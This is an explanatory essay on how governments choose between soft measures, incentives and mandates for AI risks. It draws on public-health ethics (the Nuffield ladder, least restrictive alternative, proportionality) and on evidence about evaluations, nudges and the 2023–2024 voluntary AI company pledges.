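# Choosing between soft measures, incentives and mandates for urgent AI risks

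## The range of measures and the rule of preferring the least restrictive

Governments can respond to a risk from artificial intelligence (AI) by publishing advice, asking companies for voluntary promises, offering money, imposing charges, writing legal duties or prohibiting an activity. Lawmakers face this choice often. In 2025, US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills, almost 150 of which became law (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026, *Mapping AI Policy*). Public health officials have faced the same choice for much longer, over tobacco, diet and infectious disease. The ethicists who study their work have a well-known rule, which is to rank measures by how much each restricts people and prefer the least restrictive one that works.

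When a developer (a company or other body that trains AI models) is about to release a model unusually good at breaking into software, a government can use soft measures, incentives or mandates. Soft measures inform or nudge, and the developer faces no legal penalty for declining them. A government agency could inform by testing the model and publishing what kinds of software it can break, so that the software's owners can repair it. A nudge changes how options are presented while leaving all of them open and easy to choose. For example, the agency could draft a standard release plan that gives security firms access a month early, and let developers depart from it by sending a short notice. Incentives are payments, such as a grant for each week the developer holds the model back, or charges, such as a fee that rises with the model's measured hacking ability. Mandates are legal requirements,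 such as passing an outside test before release, or prohibitions, such as a ban on the release with penalties for disobedience.

Three technical terms recur in debates about such measures. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at the time. *Deciding How to Respond* (Fourie, 2025) uses a narrower definition from 2023 that also requires capabilities that could seriously threaten public safety. The broader definition is more useful for choosing a measure, because officials often have to choose before they know how dangerous a model is. Compute means the chips and data centre capacity that developers use to train and run models. A model has open weights if its developer has released its trained parameters for anyone to download, which nobody can undo in practice.

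### Sorting the instruments

The political scientist Christopher Hood classified policy instruments by the resource a government draws on. *The Policy Instrument Approaches* (2017), a guide from the International Public Policy Association, lists four: nodality (its position at the centre of social and information networks), authority (its legal or official power to command and prohibit), treasure (its money and other exchangeable goods) and organisation (its people, skills and land). A simpler scheme, from Vedung, Bemelmans-Videc and Rist in 1998, divides instruments into sermons, carrots and sticks. As Fourie notes, the two schemes overlap but don't match exactly. Sermons are mostly nodality and sticks largely authority, while carrots include treasure and part of organisation.

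Fourie builds a grid of Hood's four resources and four levels of intervention, and fills it with illustrative examples for AI. Some examples appear in two columns because they draw on two resources.

| Level | Information | Authority | Money | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enabling | Ethical charters, best-practice guides, awareness campaigns | National AI strategies, voluntary impact assessment templates | Pilot grants, innovation prizes, seed funding | Temporary taskforces, advisory boards |
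| Steering | Voluntary transparency registries, public scorecards | Technical standards, certification with soft enforcement | Tax credits, subsidies for compliance tools | Semi-independent oversight bodies, observatories on AI use |
| Compulsory | Mandatory impact assessments | Binding limits on harmful uses, mandatory impact assessments | Grants tied to compliance, differentiated taxation | Permanent regulators, dedicated inspectorates |
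| Command | State-run risk dashboards, mandatory disclosure portals | Constitutional or treaty commitments, procurement rules | Procurement rules, large-scale fiscal reallocation | State-owned AI infrastructure, in-house development of critical systems |

The resource a measure uses doesn't determine how strict it is. A national AI strategy uses authority but binds nobody, while a disclosure portal deals only in information but may be mandatory. The four levels are a less reliable guide to how much a measure restricts developers, because they mix the pressure a government puts on others with the commitments it makes itself. State-owned infrastructure is in the command row, but it leaves private developers with every option they had before. A grant tied to compliance is in the compulsory row, even though a developer can turn it down.

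The last column is easy to overlook when the discussion covers only what to do to companies. O'Hare's typology of government action, reproduced in an *Analytic Note* on the tools of government, includes "make" and "buy" alongside taxing, subsidising, obliging, prohibiting, imploring and informing. In the case of the hacking model, a government could hire people to repair vulnerable public software, or buy that service, without imposing anything on the developer.

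Neither scheme determines whom a measure should target. Curl and Rozenshtein identify seven groups of actors, ranging from chip designers and cloud providers to developers and end users. A government worried about hacking could therefore target compute before anyone trains a model, or the people who misuse the model after release.

### The Nuffield ladder

For a ranking by restriction one has to turn to public health. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, in *Public health: ethical issues*, published what it called the intervention ladder in 2007. This British advisory body wanted a way to compare policies by how far they intrude on people. From the bottom, the eight rungs are:

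1. Do nothing, or simply monitor the situation.
2. Provide information, for example through campaigns that encourage people to walk more.
3. Enable choice, by building cycle lanes or offering help to stop smoking.
4. Guide choice by changing the default, as when a restaurant serves a healthier side dish unless the customer asks for chips.
5. Guide choice by incentives, such as tax breaks on bicycles for commuting.
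6. Guide choice by disincentives, such as cigarette taxes or charges for driving into a city centre.
7. Restrict choice, by taking unhealthy ingredients out of food or unhealthy food out of shops.
8. Eliminate choice, as with the compulsory isolation of patients who have an infectious disease.

Most of the measures against the hacking model are easy to place on this list. The published test results belong on the second rung, the standard release plan on the fourth, the grant on the fifth, the fee on the sixth and the compulsory test on the seventh. A ban is harder to place. If it covers only open weights, the developer can still sell access to a model that runs on its own servers, so the ban restricts choice without eliminating it. The government could also use a measure from the third rung and lend the developer skilled security testers, so that a company that wants to be careful can be.

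Dawson (2016), in *Snakes and Ladders*, objected to the ladder's bottom rung because monitoring is real work and quite different from doing nothing. When the Council adapted the ladder to COVID-19 in *Responding to public health threats* (2022), it gave active monitoring its own rung. It also dropped the separate rungs for incentives and disincentives, leaving seven rungs. The difference between monitoring and doing nothing matters for AI because monitoring requires staff who can test models and may require access to unreleased models.

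The Council holds that doing nothing also needs a justification, because people may come to harm while the government stands aside. Inaction does not always leave people freer, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Health Ethics* gives the example of companies that undermine choice through misinformation or manipulative advertising when no government acts as a counterweight. Measures on the low rungs restrict people little but can still cause harm. The Council describes an Australian programme that taught children to cycle safely but raised their risk of injury, doubling it among boys, probably because the trained children or their parents became more confident.

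How to measure restriction, and whether the rungs stand in the right order, is a separate and contested matter.

### The least restrictive alternative and proportionality

The ladder ranks measures but gives no rule for choosing among them. The usual rule is the principle of the least restrictive alternative. Saghai (2014), in *Radically questioning the principle of the least restrictive alternative*, states the version that most public health ethicists hold: when two measures would both deal effectively with a problem and are equal in all other morally relevant respects, officials ought to prefer the one that restricts personal liberty less. Both conditions are essential, but loose statements of the principle often omit the second.

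An example that Saghai takes from Nir Eyal shows why this condition belongs in the principle. A university hospital must assign some patients to trainees, who succeed less often than trained staff. The hospital could make trainees the default and let any patient who insists see someone fully trained, knowing that many will be too embarrassed to insist. Or it could draw lots and leave patients who refuse the result to seek treatment elsewhere, perhaps at a high price. The default restricts patients less, but it works partly through shame and favours the confident. Eyal prefers the lottery and concludes that the principle is objectionable. Saghai replies that the example is a counterexample only to the version of the principle with one condition, because the two arrangements differ morally in more than how much they restrict liberty.

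Saghai nonetheless rejects the full version too, for two reasons. First, real policies almost never differ only in how much they restrict people, so the principle rarely decides anything. Second, it stretches a rule of US constitutional law meant to protect fundamental liberties, such as freedom of movement, to cover trivial ones, such as selling soft drinks in very large cups. The second objection matters for AI because it is far from clear that a company's freedom to release a product is a fundamental liberty like freedom of movement. The first seems to describe real policies correctly, which leaves the principle as a tie-breaker and means that most choices between policies need another basis.

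Proportionality requires that the size and likelihood of the harm a measure prevents justify the burdens it imposes. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI model capable of hacking has a 10% chance of causing a major attack if its developer releases it at once. A request to delay would cut the chance to 6%, since the developer might refuse, and a legal duty to delay would cut it to 2%. The principle of the least restrictive alternative does not apply here because the two measures are not equally effective. Officials have to decide whether reducing the risk by a further four percentage points justifies the extra burden of a legal duty, which depends on how bad a major attack would be and what would be lost by delaying the release.

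A measure can pass either standard and fail the other. A total ban might be the only way to stop a model from helping with a minor nuisance, but it would still be disproportionate. A compulsory one-month delay might be a small burden compared with the serious attacks it would prevent, but it would not be the least restrictive option if the developer would have agreed to the same delay when asked.

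Writers on the subject draw the boundary in different places. The Nuffield Council, following the European Commission, groups three tests under proportionality: whether the goal is important enough to justify the means (balancing), how far the means will achieve the goal (suitability), and whether a less intrusive means would achieve it with "adequate effectiveness" (necessity). Adequate effectiveness is a weaker requirement than equal effectiveness. If officials regarded a 6% chance of attack as tolerable, the Council's necessity test would favour the request over the legal duty, whereas Saghai's formula would not settle the choice. Much of the argument over voluntary measures for AI developers depends on whether a milder measure has to work as well as a stricter one or only well enough.

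Childress, Faden and colleagues (2002), in *Public Health Ethics*, treat proportionality as one of five separate conditions for a policy that overrides liberty or another moral consideration. The policy must be likely to work, its benefits must outweigh the considerations it infringes (proportionality), it must be necessary, it must infringe as little as possible, and officials must explain it publicly to those affected.

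In AI policy, "proportionate" usually has this balancing sense, with some concern for industry added. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls regulation proportionate when obligations are commensurate with the risk and companies have the resources to comply and can keep innovating. Policymakers usually try to achieve this by exempting everyone below a threshold. California's SB 1047, a bill on frontier models that the governor vetoed, set its threshold at $100 million in training costs. Training cost is easy to measure but is only a proxy for danger, and the bill would not have covered a cheaply trained model that was good at breaking into software.

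### Two readings of the ladder

People who invoke the ladder often mean different things by it. On the justification reading, a stronger measure needs a stronger justification. On the sequence reading, officials must try milder measures and see them fail before they move to stronger ones. Both readings lead to the same choice when there is plenty of time and failure does little harm, but they lead to different choices for the hacking model. Under the justification reading, a government may go straight to a compulsory test if it has good reason to expect that a request would not work. Under the sequence reading, it must make the request first, and it may learn that the request has failed only after thousands of people have downloaded the model's open weights.

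The Nuffield Council's text supports the justification reading. It says that measures on higher rungs need stronger justification, and it warns that the ladder is not a formula. The 2022 version adds that the most effective policy will probably combine measures from several rungs, which makes little sense if officials have to exhaust each rung in turn. The sequence reading has a clear source in a framework that Ross Upshur proposed in 2002. NCCHPP's *Adapted Summary of a Public Health Ethics Framework* (2016), from a Canadian centre for public health policy, quotes the framework's central rule: "more coercive methods should be employed only when less coercive methods have failed."

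Childress and colleagues argue, for example, that paying tuberculosis patients to finish their treatment takes priority, other things being equal, over detaining them until they do. Anyone who favours detention carries the burden of proof, which means holding a good-faith belief, backed by defensible reasons, that coercion is necessary. This standard is demanding, but in many contexts it does not require officials to try the alternatives first, so they can act on a forecast that those would fail.

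Dawson thinks people who see a picture of a ladder will more naturally read it as a sequence of steps, and points out that the British coalition government used the Council's ladder to defend voluntary deals with industry and a reliance on information. Dawson argues against that approach with the example of rising alcohol use. Information may do nothing, and higher prices may fall hardest on the poor, so limits on opening hours could be more effective and fairer than any measure lower on the ladder. A government that climbed rung by rung would try those limits only after a series of other measures had failed.

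Dawson considers an alternative from the legal scholar Lawrence Gostin, who would have officials set the health goal first and then choose the least intrusive means that can best achieve it. Dawson finds this close to trivial, since nobody would knowingly restrict people more than the goal demands, and also easy to get around, since an official who wants a strict measure can redefine the goal. The charge of triviality looks too strong, because governments do write broader rules than they need, and having to justify each stricter step restrains them. The worry about goals is harder to answer. Only a ban will ensure that the hacking model never helps a single attacker, but several milder measures might be enough if the goal is to give software owners three months to make repairs. Officials who rely on the ladder therefore have to justify their goal as well as the measure they choose.

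*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) presents a computer model of AI oversight in which the regulator largely fits the justification reading. The regulator's response is low, medium or high when the rate of AI incidents passes 0.05, 0.15 or 0.25, respectively. Its measures range from voluntary commitments and advisories through audits to sanctions. Under its fixed rules, the waiting period grows from three rounds for a voluntary commitment to ten for a sanction. An emergency investigation has no waiting period and overrides all the other measures after a critical incident. Its real-world counterpart is the shutdown of Cruise's robotaxis.

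## How restrictiveness is measured, for people and for companies

The Nuffield ladder ranks measures by restriction but includes no method for measuring it. The philosopher Alberto Giubilini proposed one while ranking policies for getting children vaccinated. Giubilini counts a policy as restrictive to the extent that it infringes people's autonomy, meaning their control over their own evaluations and choices. The ranking runs from the least restrictive policy to the most:

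1. Persuasion, which gives parents facts and reasons.
2. Nudges, such as vaccinating children at school unless their parents opt out.
3. Financial incentives, paid to parents who vaccinate.
4. Disincentives, which in ascending order are withholding state benefits, taxing refusal, and keeping unvaccinated children out of school and day care.
5. Compulsion, which makes refusal illegal.

Persuasion is the least restrictive because parents can weigh the reasons and reject them. Nudges bypass some of that weighing. Opel and colleagues found that 83% of parents resisted a doctor's vaccine recommendation when the doctor opened by asking what they wanted to do, compared with 26% when the doctor talked as though the shots would go ahead. A payment is more restrictive than a nudge because it gives parents a reason to act against their own view, and a poor family may find it impossible to refuse.

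Disincentives rank as more restrictive than incentives because people feel a loss more keenly than an equal gain, a tendency called loss aversion. Withholding a benefit deprives parents of money they had counted on, a tax takes money they already have, and exclusion from school deprives the child of something money cannot fully replace. Compulsion restricts people most because a state can attach heavier penalties to an illegal act than to a legal one, and because many people dislike breaking the law. The size of the sums can change this order. Giubilini suggests that a $57 offer may put less pressure on some parents than a $57 penalty, while a $100 offer might put equal pressure on them and a $150 offer more.

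### Two criteria

A policy can be restrictive because it limits someone severely or because it limits many people. Giubilini uses an example to show how these criteria can conflict. Two policies apply to a population of one million, and the restriction on each person is scored from 0 (none) to 100. Policy A restricts one person to degree 50 and no one else. Policy B restricts all one million to degree 49. An official who considered only the most restricted person would choose B. Multiplying the degree of restriction by the number of people restricted gives 50 for A and 49 million for B, and Giubilini concludes that A is clearly the less restrictive policy.

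Under the rule that combines these criteria, officials should prefer the policy that restricts its worst-affected person least (a form of maximin), unless enough people would face some lesser restriction to outweigh that. Giubilini doesn't say how many people would be enough and admits that the rule rests on an intuition about fairness.

The rule explains why either a nudge or an incentive can be the more restrictive policy. Almost everyone shares the mental habits that make defaults work, so a default restricts many people slightly. A payment restricts only those who are too poor to refuse it, but it may restrict them a good deal. Suppose, with invented figures, that a default restricts each of one million parents to degree 2, and that a payment restricts only poor parents, each to degree 30. If 100,000 parents are that poor, the payment is more restrictive both per person affected and in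 total, at 3 million against 2 million. If only 50 are, its total drops to 1,500, and there is a good case for ranking the nudge as more restrictive. Giubilini also thinks that parents with strong objections will notice a default and opt out, so it mainly affects those who do not much mind.

### Threats, offers and legal requirements

Giubilini holds that a policy coerces people when it leaves them no reasonable alternative to doing something they would otherwise not do. Coercion is therefore narrower than restriction. A default may restrict parents by bypassing their judgement, but it does not coerce those who can easily opt out. A large enough offer, however, can coerce. Parents who oppose vaccination but cannot feed their family without the payment may have as little real choice as parents who face a heavy fine.

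Many philosophers reject this last step. Robert Nozick's account compares each proposal with a baseline, the situation the person would otherwise be in. A threat makes people worse off than the baseline if they refuse, while an offer makes them better off if they accept. On his account, only threats coerce, because someone who turns down an offer has lost nothing. *Coercive Wage Offers*, which covers the same dispute in employment, reports that twentieth-century scholarship tended to associate coercion only with threats. In public health, *Coercive public health policies need context-specific ethical justifications* (Johnson, Ndlovu and colleagues, 2024) adapts Nozick's view and defines coercion as using a credible threat to keep someone from doing something.

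These accounts depend on the choice of baseline. *How Mandatory can We Make Vaccination?* (Saunders 2022) points out that vaccine passports, which let vaccinated people go where others cannot, are an incentive if the baseline is a universal lockdown and a disincentive if it is life before the pandemic. Alan Wertheimer uses a moral baseline, set by how people are entitled to be treated, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, he accepts that several baselines are useful and that the choice depends on what is at issue.

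If a government promises a developer a large contract for delaying the hacking model, Nozick's account treats the promise as an offer, which cannot coerce. If the government instead says it will cancel a contract the developer already holds unless the developer delays, that is a threat. Giubilini would ask in both cases whether the developer could reasonably refuse. That question is the better guide to how much choice remains, although it gives little weight to the fact that a developer who declines a new contract keeps everything it had.

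Saunders adds a distinction, missing from both accounts, between legally requiring something and attaching a disadvantage to refusing it. Only the legal requirement is a true mandate, since refusal otherwise remains legal, however great the disadvantage. Exclusion from school can therefore be a sanction for disobeying a vaccination law, or part of a lawful choice between having both vaccination and schooling and having neither. Giubilini calls exclusion from school "mandatory vaccination", but Saunders counts it as a mandate only if the law also requires vaccination.

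Saunders does not think that mandates are always worse. A mandate with a £5 fine leaves people no permitted alternative, but they can easily disobey and pay, whereas a crushing tax leaves them a permitted alternative that they cannot afford. It is hard to say which restricts people more, because they affect freedom in different ways. A mandate can also work much like a tax in practice, since people sometimes treat a fine as a price and do more of what it penalises. A very rich developer might treat a modest fine for skipping a safety test as a price too.

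Saunders suggests that a government can also soften a mandate by requiring less of people, not only by putting less pressure on them to comply. It could require everyone to attend an appointment at a vaccine clinic but let them refuse the vaccine. People who had merely put it off would probably accept, and staff could correct some false beliefs. Similarly, a government could require the developer of the hacking model to meet official testers and hear their findings before release, but let the developer decide whether to release it.

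*Demandingness and Public Health Ethics* also distinguishes how much a policy asks of people from how strongly it pressures them to comply, noting that heavy penalties could coerce people into something as undemanding as taking fluoride pills. Giubilini could ignore this distinction when ranking vaccination policies because they all aim at the same act. AI measures aim at very different acts, from filling in a form to abandoning a product, so any ranking of them has to record both the demand and the pressure.

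### Objections to ranking by liberty alone

Dawson doubts that the rungs of the Nuffield ladder have a clear order. A cycle lane costs more than a leaflet, but it restricts nobody and gives cyclists a choice they lacked. If the objection is to pushing people in a particular direction, Dawson also sees no reason why taxing tobacco should be worse than paying smokers to quit. Loss aversion partly answers the tobacco point, though studies disagree on whether people are loss-averse about money. Dawson seems right about cycle lanes, so enabling measures do not belong above information on a scale of restriction.

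Dawson's deeper objection is that liberty is only one value among several, and that changing how much of it people have will also affect fairness and health. Byskov (2019), in *Qualitative and quantitative interpretations of the least restrictive means*, replies that officials compare liberty only when other things are equal, a condition already in Saghai's version of the principle. Dawson had anticipated this reply and answers, much as Saghai does, that other things are hardly ever equal.

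In *A balanced intervention ladder* (2015), Griffiths and West object that the Nuffield ladder treats every intervention as a loss of autonomy. They propose a ladder with a positive side for measures that enhance autonomy and a negative side for measures that diminish it. They argue that some interventions belong on the positive side even under John Stuart Mill's account of liberty as non-interference. A defender of the original ladder can reply that it measures only freedom from interference, which a subsidy or a clinic does not increase. Byskov finds this implausible, because poor parents gain little from being left alone to choose a vaccine they cannot afford.

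Officials who use a two-sided ladder must still rank the measures on its negative side. Byskov would consider which freedoms a measure restricts, as well as how many. For example, the freedom to care for one's children is worth more than the freedom to choose between two equally good brands of washing liquid. The drawback is that someone must decide which freedoms are valuable, and a government that wants a strict measure has an obvious interest in the answer. But comparing a ban on publishing research with a ban on selling a product seems to require some judgement of this kind.

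A third challenge is to accept the ranking but deny that policymakers should usually choose the least restrictive option. In *Justifying the More Restrictive Alternative*, Johnson and Matlock (2022) imagine a gene that makes bacteria resistant to an important class of antibiotics and that spreads from farms to hospitals. One policy limits the use of these drugs in hospitals. The other caps doctors' prescriptions, bans the drugs in livestock, fines farmers who keep using them, and taxes farm use of other antibiotics that could worsen the resistance.

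Johnson and Matlock consider the second policy more restrictive, but justifiable if it is significantly more effective and if its burdens fall more accurately on those responsible. Farmers would count as responsible if they helped cause the resistance, could have known about it and had alternatives, but carried on anyway. Both justifications depend on evidence about how resistance spreads, much of which does not yet exist.

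Fumagalli (2024), in *Antimicrobial Resistance, One Health Interventions and the Least Restrictive Alternative Principle*, replies that the broader policy may not be more restrictive. Johnson and Matlock seem to add up restrictions across everyone affected. By that count, making all passengers on public transport wear masks would be more restrictive than forcibly isolating a few infected people, which seems clearly wrong. Fumagalli prefers to look at the individuals a policy affects most. Fumagalli also denies that there should be a presumption in favour of the less restrictive policy, since nobody has shown that protecting personal freedom is systematically more important than protecting people from infection.

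The mask example is a strong objection to simple addition, but looking only at the worst-affected person gives the wrong answer in Giubilini's case of one million people. Giubilini's combined rule gives the right answer in both cases, as long as a mask counts as a slight burden and a burden of degree 49 counts as a serious one.

### Whether a company's liberty counts

When a government acts on an AI model, its direct target is usually a company. According to Byskov, Griffiths and West find two reasons in Mill for limiting interference: individuals are the best judges of their own interests, and social institutions exist to promote people's reflective self-determination. The first reason applies in part to companies, because a developer knows its business better than officials do. But it covers only the developer's own interests, and the hacking model would mainly endanger other people. The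 second does not seem to apply to companies at all, because a company, though it has procedures for making choices, does not have a life of its own that those choices could shape.

The fact that a company can deserve blame does not show that it has a claim to be left alone. The best argument for linking the two builds on Johnson and Matlock, who draw on work by Deborah Tollefsen to treat groups as agents that a state can hold to account. To deserve blame, an agent must be able to foresee a harm and avoid it, which a company can do. But an agent has a claim to liberty only if losing it would be bad for the agent in its own right, and it is far from clear that anything is bad for a company except through the people connected with it. A company's freedom can still matter a good deal for their sake, as a newspaper's freedom matters to its writers and readers.

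If only people count, parts of Giubilini's ranking change. The order of incentives and disincentives depends on loss aversion and on the situation of people too poor to refuse. A large company's board may well treat missing out on a $10 million grant and paying a $10 million fee as the same loss, so the two measures would rank about equally. Managers can be loss-averse too, so evidence is needed on how boards see the two. A small developer might be unable to refuse a grant, but giving up a business decision for money is not the same hardship as giving up a deeply held belief about one's child.

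A rule's effects on individuals need to be counted separately from its effects on the company. Employees may be unable to publish or release their work, researchers may lose access to a model they want to study, and users may lose a tool they rely on. A uniform rule affects small developers by far the most, because a test that a large developer can easily afford could close a firm of ten people. Exempting small developers would make the rule less restrictive by Giubilini's first criterion, but could also let a dangerous model through.

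A government can also restrict people indirectly by putting pressure on a company. Johnson and colleagues describe a similar effect in public health, where a policy may lead people or groups to coerce one another. In June 2026 The National reported that the US Department of Commerce had forced Anthropic to disable access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for foreign nationals, whether inside or outside the United States. The order was addressed to one company, but it cut off people in every other country, whatever they used the models for. Assessing only the burden on Anthropic would therefore miss most of the restriction.

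The free speech objection to such measures concerns these people as well as the developer. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a US free speech group, told The National that people who develop and use AI keep their free speech rights under the First Amendment, including the rights to share and receive information, to speak anonymously and to be free from compelled speech. He also complained that the government had not explained how it decided who could have access.

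If the objection is sound, a restriction on a model may infringe a fundamental liberty, and officials can no longer treat the restriction as an ordinary product rule. The objection does not depend on companies having moral standing, because users have their own interest in receiving information. Its force varies with the measure. A ban on open weights limits sharing, an identity check ends anonymity, and a duty to publish test results compels speech. A confidential test before release raises the objection mainly because it delays the release.

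One reply is that the hacking model can write working code that breaks into a computer, so restricting that ability is more like controlling a tool than censoring a book. This reply doesn't justify banning the whole model, which would also remove other uses such as explaining a law or translating a letter. The objection is therefore strongest against broad bans, and it favours blocking only the hacking ability, if developers can do that reliably. The First Amendment applies only in the US, but the interests that Coleman lists matter to people elsewhere.

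### Three AI measures re-ranked

Suppose a government is considering three measures for the hacking model: a month of compulsory outside testing before release, a ban on open weights that still lets the developer sell access, and an identity check on every user. The model would have 5 million ordinary users and another 10,000 who need anonymity or lack documents, such as dissidents and refugees. Another 2,000 researchers and small developers want to build on it, and the developer has 500 employees. The invented scores below use Giubilini's scale from 0 to 100, and the last column treats the company as one more individual.

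| Measure | Ordinary users | Users needing anonymity | Researchers and small developers | Employees | Highest score for a person | Total for people | Score for the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-month test | 1 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 5,025,000 | 20 |
| Open weights ban | 0 | 10 | 30 | 5 | 30 | 162,500 | 50 |
| Identity check | 2 | 40 | 2 | 0 | 40 | 10,404,000 | 10 |

The test is the mildest measure when ranked by the burden on the most restricted person, followed by the open weights ban and then the identity check. The ban is the mildest when ranked by total burden, followed by the test and then the identity check. The combined rule allows the number of people affected to override the first ranking, and the test's total is about 31 times the ban's. But nearly all of the test's total comes from people waiting a month for a product, which is closer to wearing a mask on a bus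 than to a restriction of degree 49. The test therefore has a better claim than the ban to be the least restrictive of the three.

The identity check is the most restrictive measure by both criteria, even though it looks mild because it prohibits no product and costs the developer little. Counting the company as an individual would obscure this, because the ban's highest score would then be 50, against 40 for the identity check, making the ban the most restrictive by the first criterion. The details of a measure can matter as much as its type. If an independent body could vouch for users without revealing their names to the developer or the government, the score for people who need anonymity might fall from 40 to 15. The identity check would then be less restrictive than the ban by the first criterion, though still more restrictive by the total.

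## Information, nudges and voluntary pledges

Soft measures restrict developers very little, so the main question is whether they work. A published evaluation puts a developer's reputation at stake, a default or template saves it work, and a pledge gives it some reason to expect that its rivals will be careful too.

### Published evaluations and reputation

An evaluation changes a developer's behaviour only if someone, most obviously customers, reads the result and acts on it. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes et al., 2025) models a market in which developers make either safe products, which cost more to make, or unsafe ones, and users decide whether to adopt them. Users can adopt everything, adopt nothing, follow a careful news outlet and pay for its investigations, or follow a careless outlet that is free and no more accurate than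 a coin toss.

Suppose every user follows the careful outlet, which identifies a developer's product correctly with probability q. A developer gains b from each adoption and pays c extra per user to make its product safe. A safe developer earns qb − c per user on average, while an unsafe one earns (1 − q)b from users the outlet misleads. Safety is the more profitable choice when (2q − 1)b is greater than c. If safety costs half as much as an adoption brings in, the outlet has to be right more than 75% of the time. If safety costs more than an adoption brings in, it is less profitable even when the outlet is always right.

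In a model by Correia da Fonseca and colleagues, users and developers copy whoever is doing better. Safe products and users willing to adopt them spread under some conditions, but not when the outlet is too unreliable or when investigation or safety costs too much. When every product is safe, a user who adopts without reading reports does better than one who pays for reports that are sometimes wrong. If enough users stop reading, developers lose their reason to be careful. A government agency that publishes its own tests free of charge would reduce this problem, because users would only have to spend time reading them.

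Correia da Fonseca and colleagues also describe real cases. In May 2024 Google's AI search answers suggested adding glue to pizza sauce, and Google adjusted the feature after the story spread. Apple apologised and let users choose whether to share recordings after The Guardian reported that contractors were listening to private conversations with Siri. OpenAI removed contract clauses that stopped departing employees from criticising it after an investigation by Vox. These faults were easy to understand and probably cheap for companies of that size to correct, whereas holding back a frontier model for months is much more expensive.

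Users in Correia da Fonseca's market have a reason to avoid unsafe products, because they are hurt by the ones they adopt. But a customer of the hacking model may be satisfied with it, because the losses fall on strangers whose software it breaks into. Bad publicity would have to work through people who care about those strangers, such as the developer's employees or large customers who fear the association.

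Published scores can also change what they measure. In the simulation in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, six developers divide their budgets between research, safety and product work, and learn from each round of scores what the tests reward. Developers who follow the scores invest in a different mix of abilities from the one customers need, so a gap opens between scores and customer satisfaction. Keeping the test questions and their weighting secret narrowed this gap on most tests but widened it on a few. The simulation is meant to generate hypotheses, not forecasts, but a safety scorecard could have the same problem. A developer could train its model to refuse hacking requests worded like those in the official test, and the model might still answer requests worded differently. An agency can make this harder by keeping its questions secret, but outsiders would then find it harder to check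 the agency's work.

### Defaults and templates

The best evidence on the size of nudge effects comes from *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022). It compares nudge trials published in academic journals with 126 randomised trials, covering 23 million people, from two of the largest nudge units in the United States. Nudge units are teams that apply behavioural research to public services. In the journal trials, the average nudge raised the share of people who took the intended action by 8.7 percentage points, an increase of about a third over the control group. In the nudge units' trials, the average was 1.4 points, or about 8%.

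DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the difference to selective publication, made worse by small trials, which often produce large effects by chance. Journals are more likely to publish those effects than null results. Most of the remaining difference comes from the kinds of nudges used. The lower figure is the better guide to what a government should expect, because the nudge units' sample includes all their trials, whether or not they worked.

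An effect of 1.4 percentage points can be worthwhile when it applies to many people. If a tax office rewords a letter to a million people, an effect that size means about 14,000 more responses at almost no cost. But only a handful of companies train frontier models. With six developers, a 1.4-point rise in compliance amounts to less than a tenth of one company, and one developer's refusal could matter more than the other five agreeing.

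The effect would probably also be different for a company. Nudges work largely on people who forget, put things off or do not much mind either way. A company deciding when to release a product worth hundreds of millions of dollars has lawyers and managers whose job is to think about it. Giubilini's point that parents with strong objections will notice a default and opt out applies even more strongly to companies. The trials are also a poor guide to defaults, since most changed the wording or design of a message and hardly any changed a default.

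Templates look more promising where a developer is willing but short of time. A ten-person company that has never written a safety assessment may well use a government form, because drafting its own would take weeks. If many companies use the same form, their assessments are also easier to compare, which helps anyone compiling a scorecard.

The standard release plan for the hacking model, which gives security firms a month of early access, can work through both convenience and reputation. A developer can depart from the plan by submitting a short notice, so convenience alone is unlikely to stop one that wants to release early. If the agency publishes the notices, though, any departure is public. Most of the pressure to follow the plan then comes from reputation, and it has the same weaknesses as other reputational pressure.

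### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

A developer might be willing to delay a release if its rivals did the same, but hurry because it expects them to hurry. If they all promise to be careful, each has some reason to revise that expectation, provided it believes the promises. A public promise also gives outsiders a standard for judging the company later.

In May 2023 President Biden and Vice President Harris called in the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to stress their responsibility for safe AI, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). That July, seven companies made eight commitments, which included testing models before release, protecting unreleased model weights from theft and helping people recognise AI-generated content. Eight more companies joined in September.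 Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored all sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83%. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

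A zero on this rubric means that the researchers found no public evidence that the company kept its promise, though it may still have kept it. This distinction matters most for the security of model weights, because a company has good reasons not to describe its defences in detail. The scores are stronger evidence against the pledges as a way to reassure rivals, because a rival has roughly the same public information as the researchers. If it cannot tell whether a promise is being kept, the promise gives it little reason to slow down.

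The pledges made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 were more specific. Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025, defining the level of severe risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored 52%. Few frameworks set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or a capability level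 at which the company would pause development.

These figures are not directly comparable with the 53% for the White House pledges. Wang and colleagues compared companies with their own promises, while Stelling and colleagues compared documents with a demanding outside standard that nobody had promised to meet. A company could therefore keep its Seoul pledge fully and still score 20%. The missing pause levels are more relevant to whether companies kept that pledge, because they come close to what the signatories had agreed to provide.

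Neither study shows how much the pledges changed. Some companies were already testing their models before 2023 and would presumably have continued. But companies that signed the Seoul pledge agreed to produce a document by a set date, and a good number of them then produced one. Pledges seem to have worked reasonably well at getting companies to publish information. Statutory disclosure and the EU code of practice have since partly taken over that role. There is much less evidence that the pledges made any company give up something it wanted to do.

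### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

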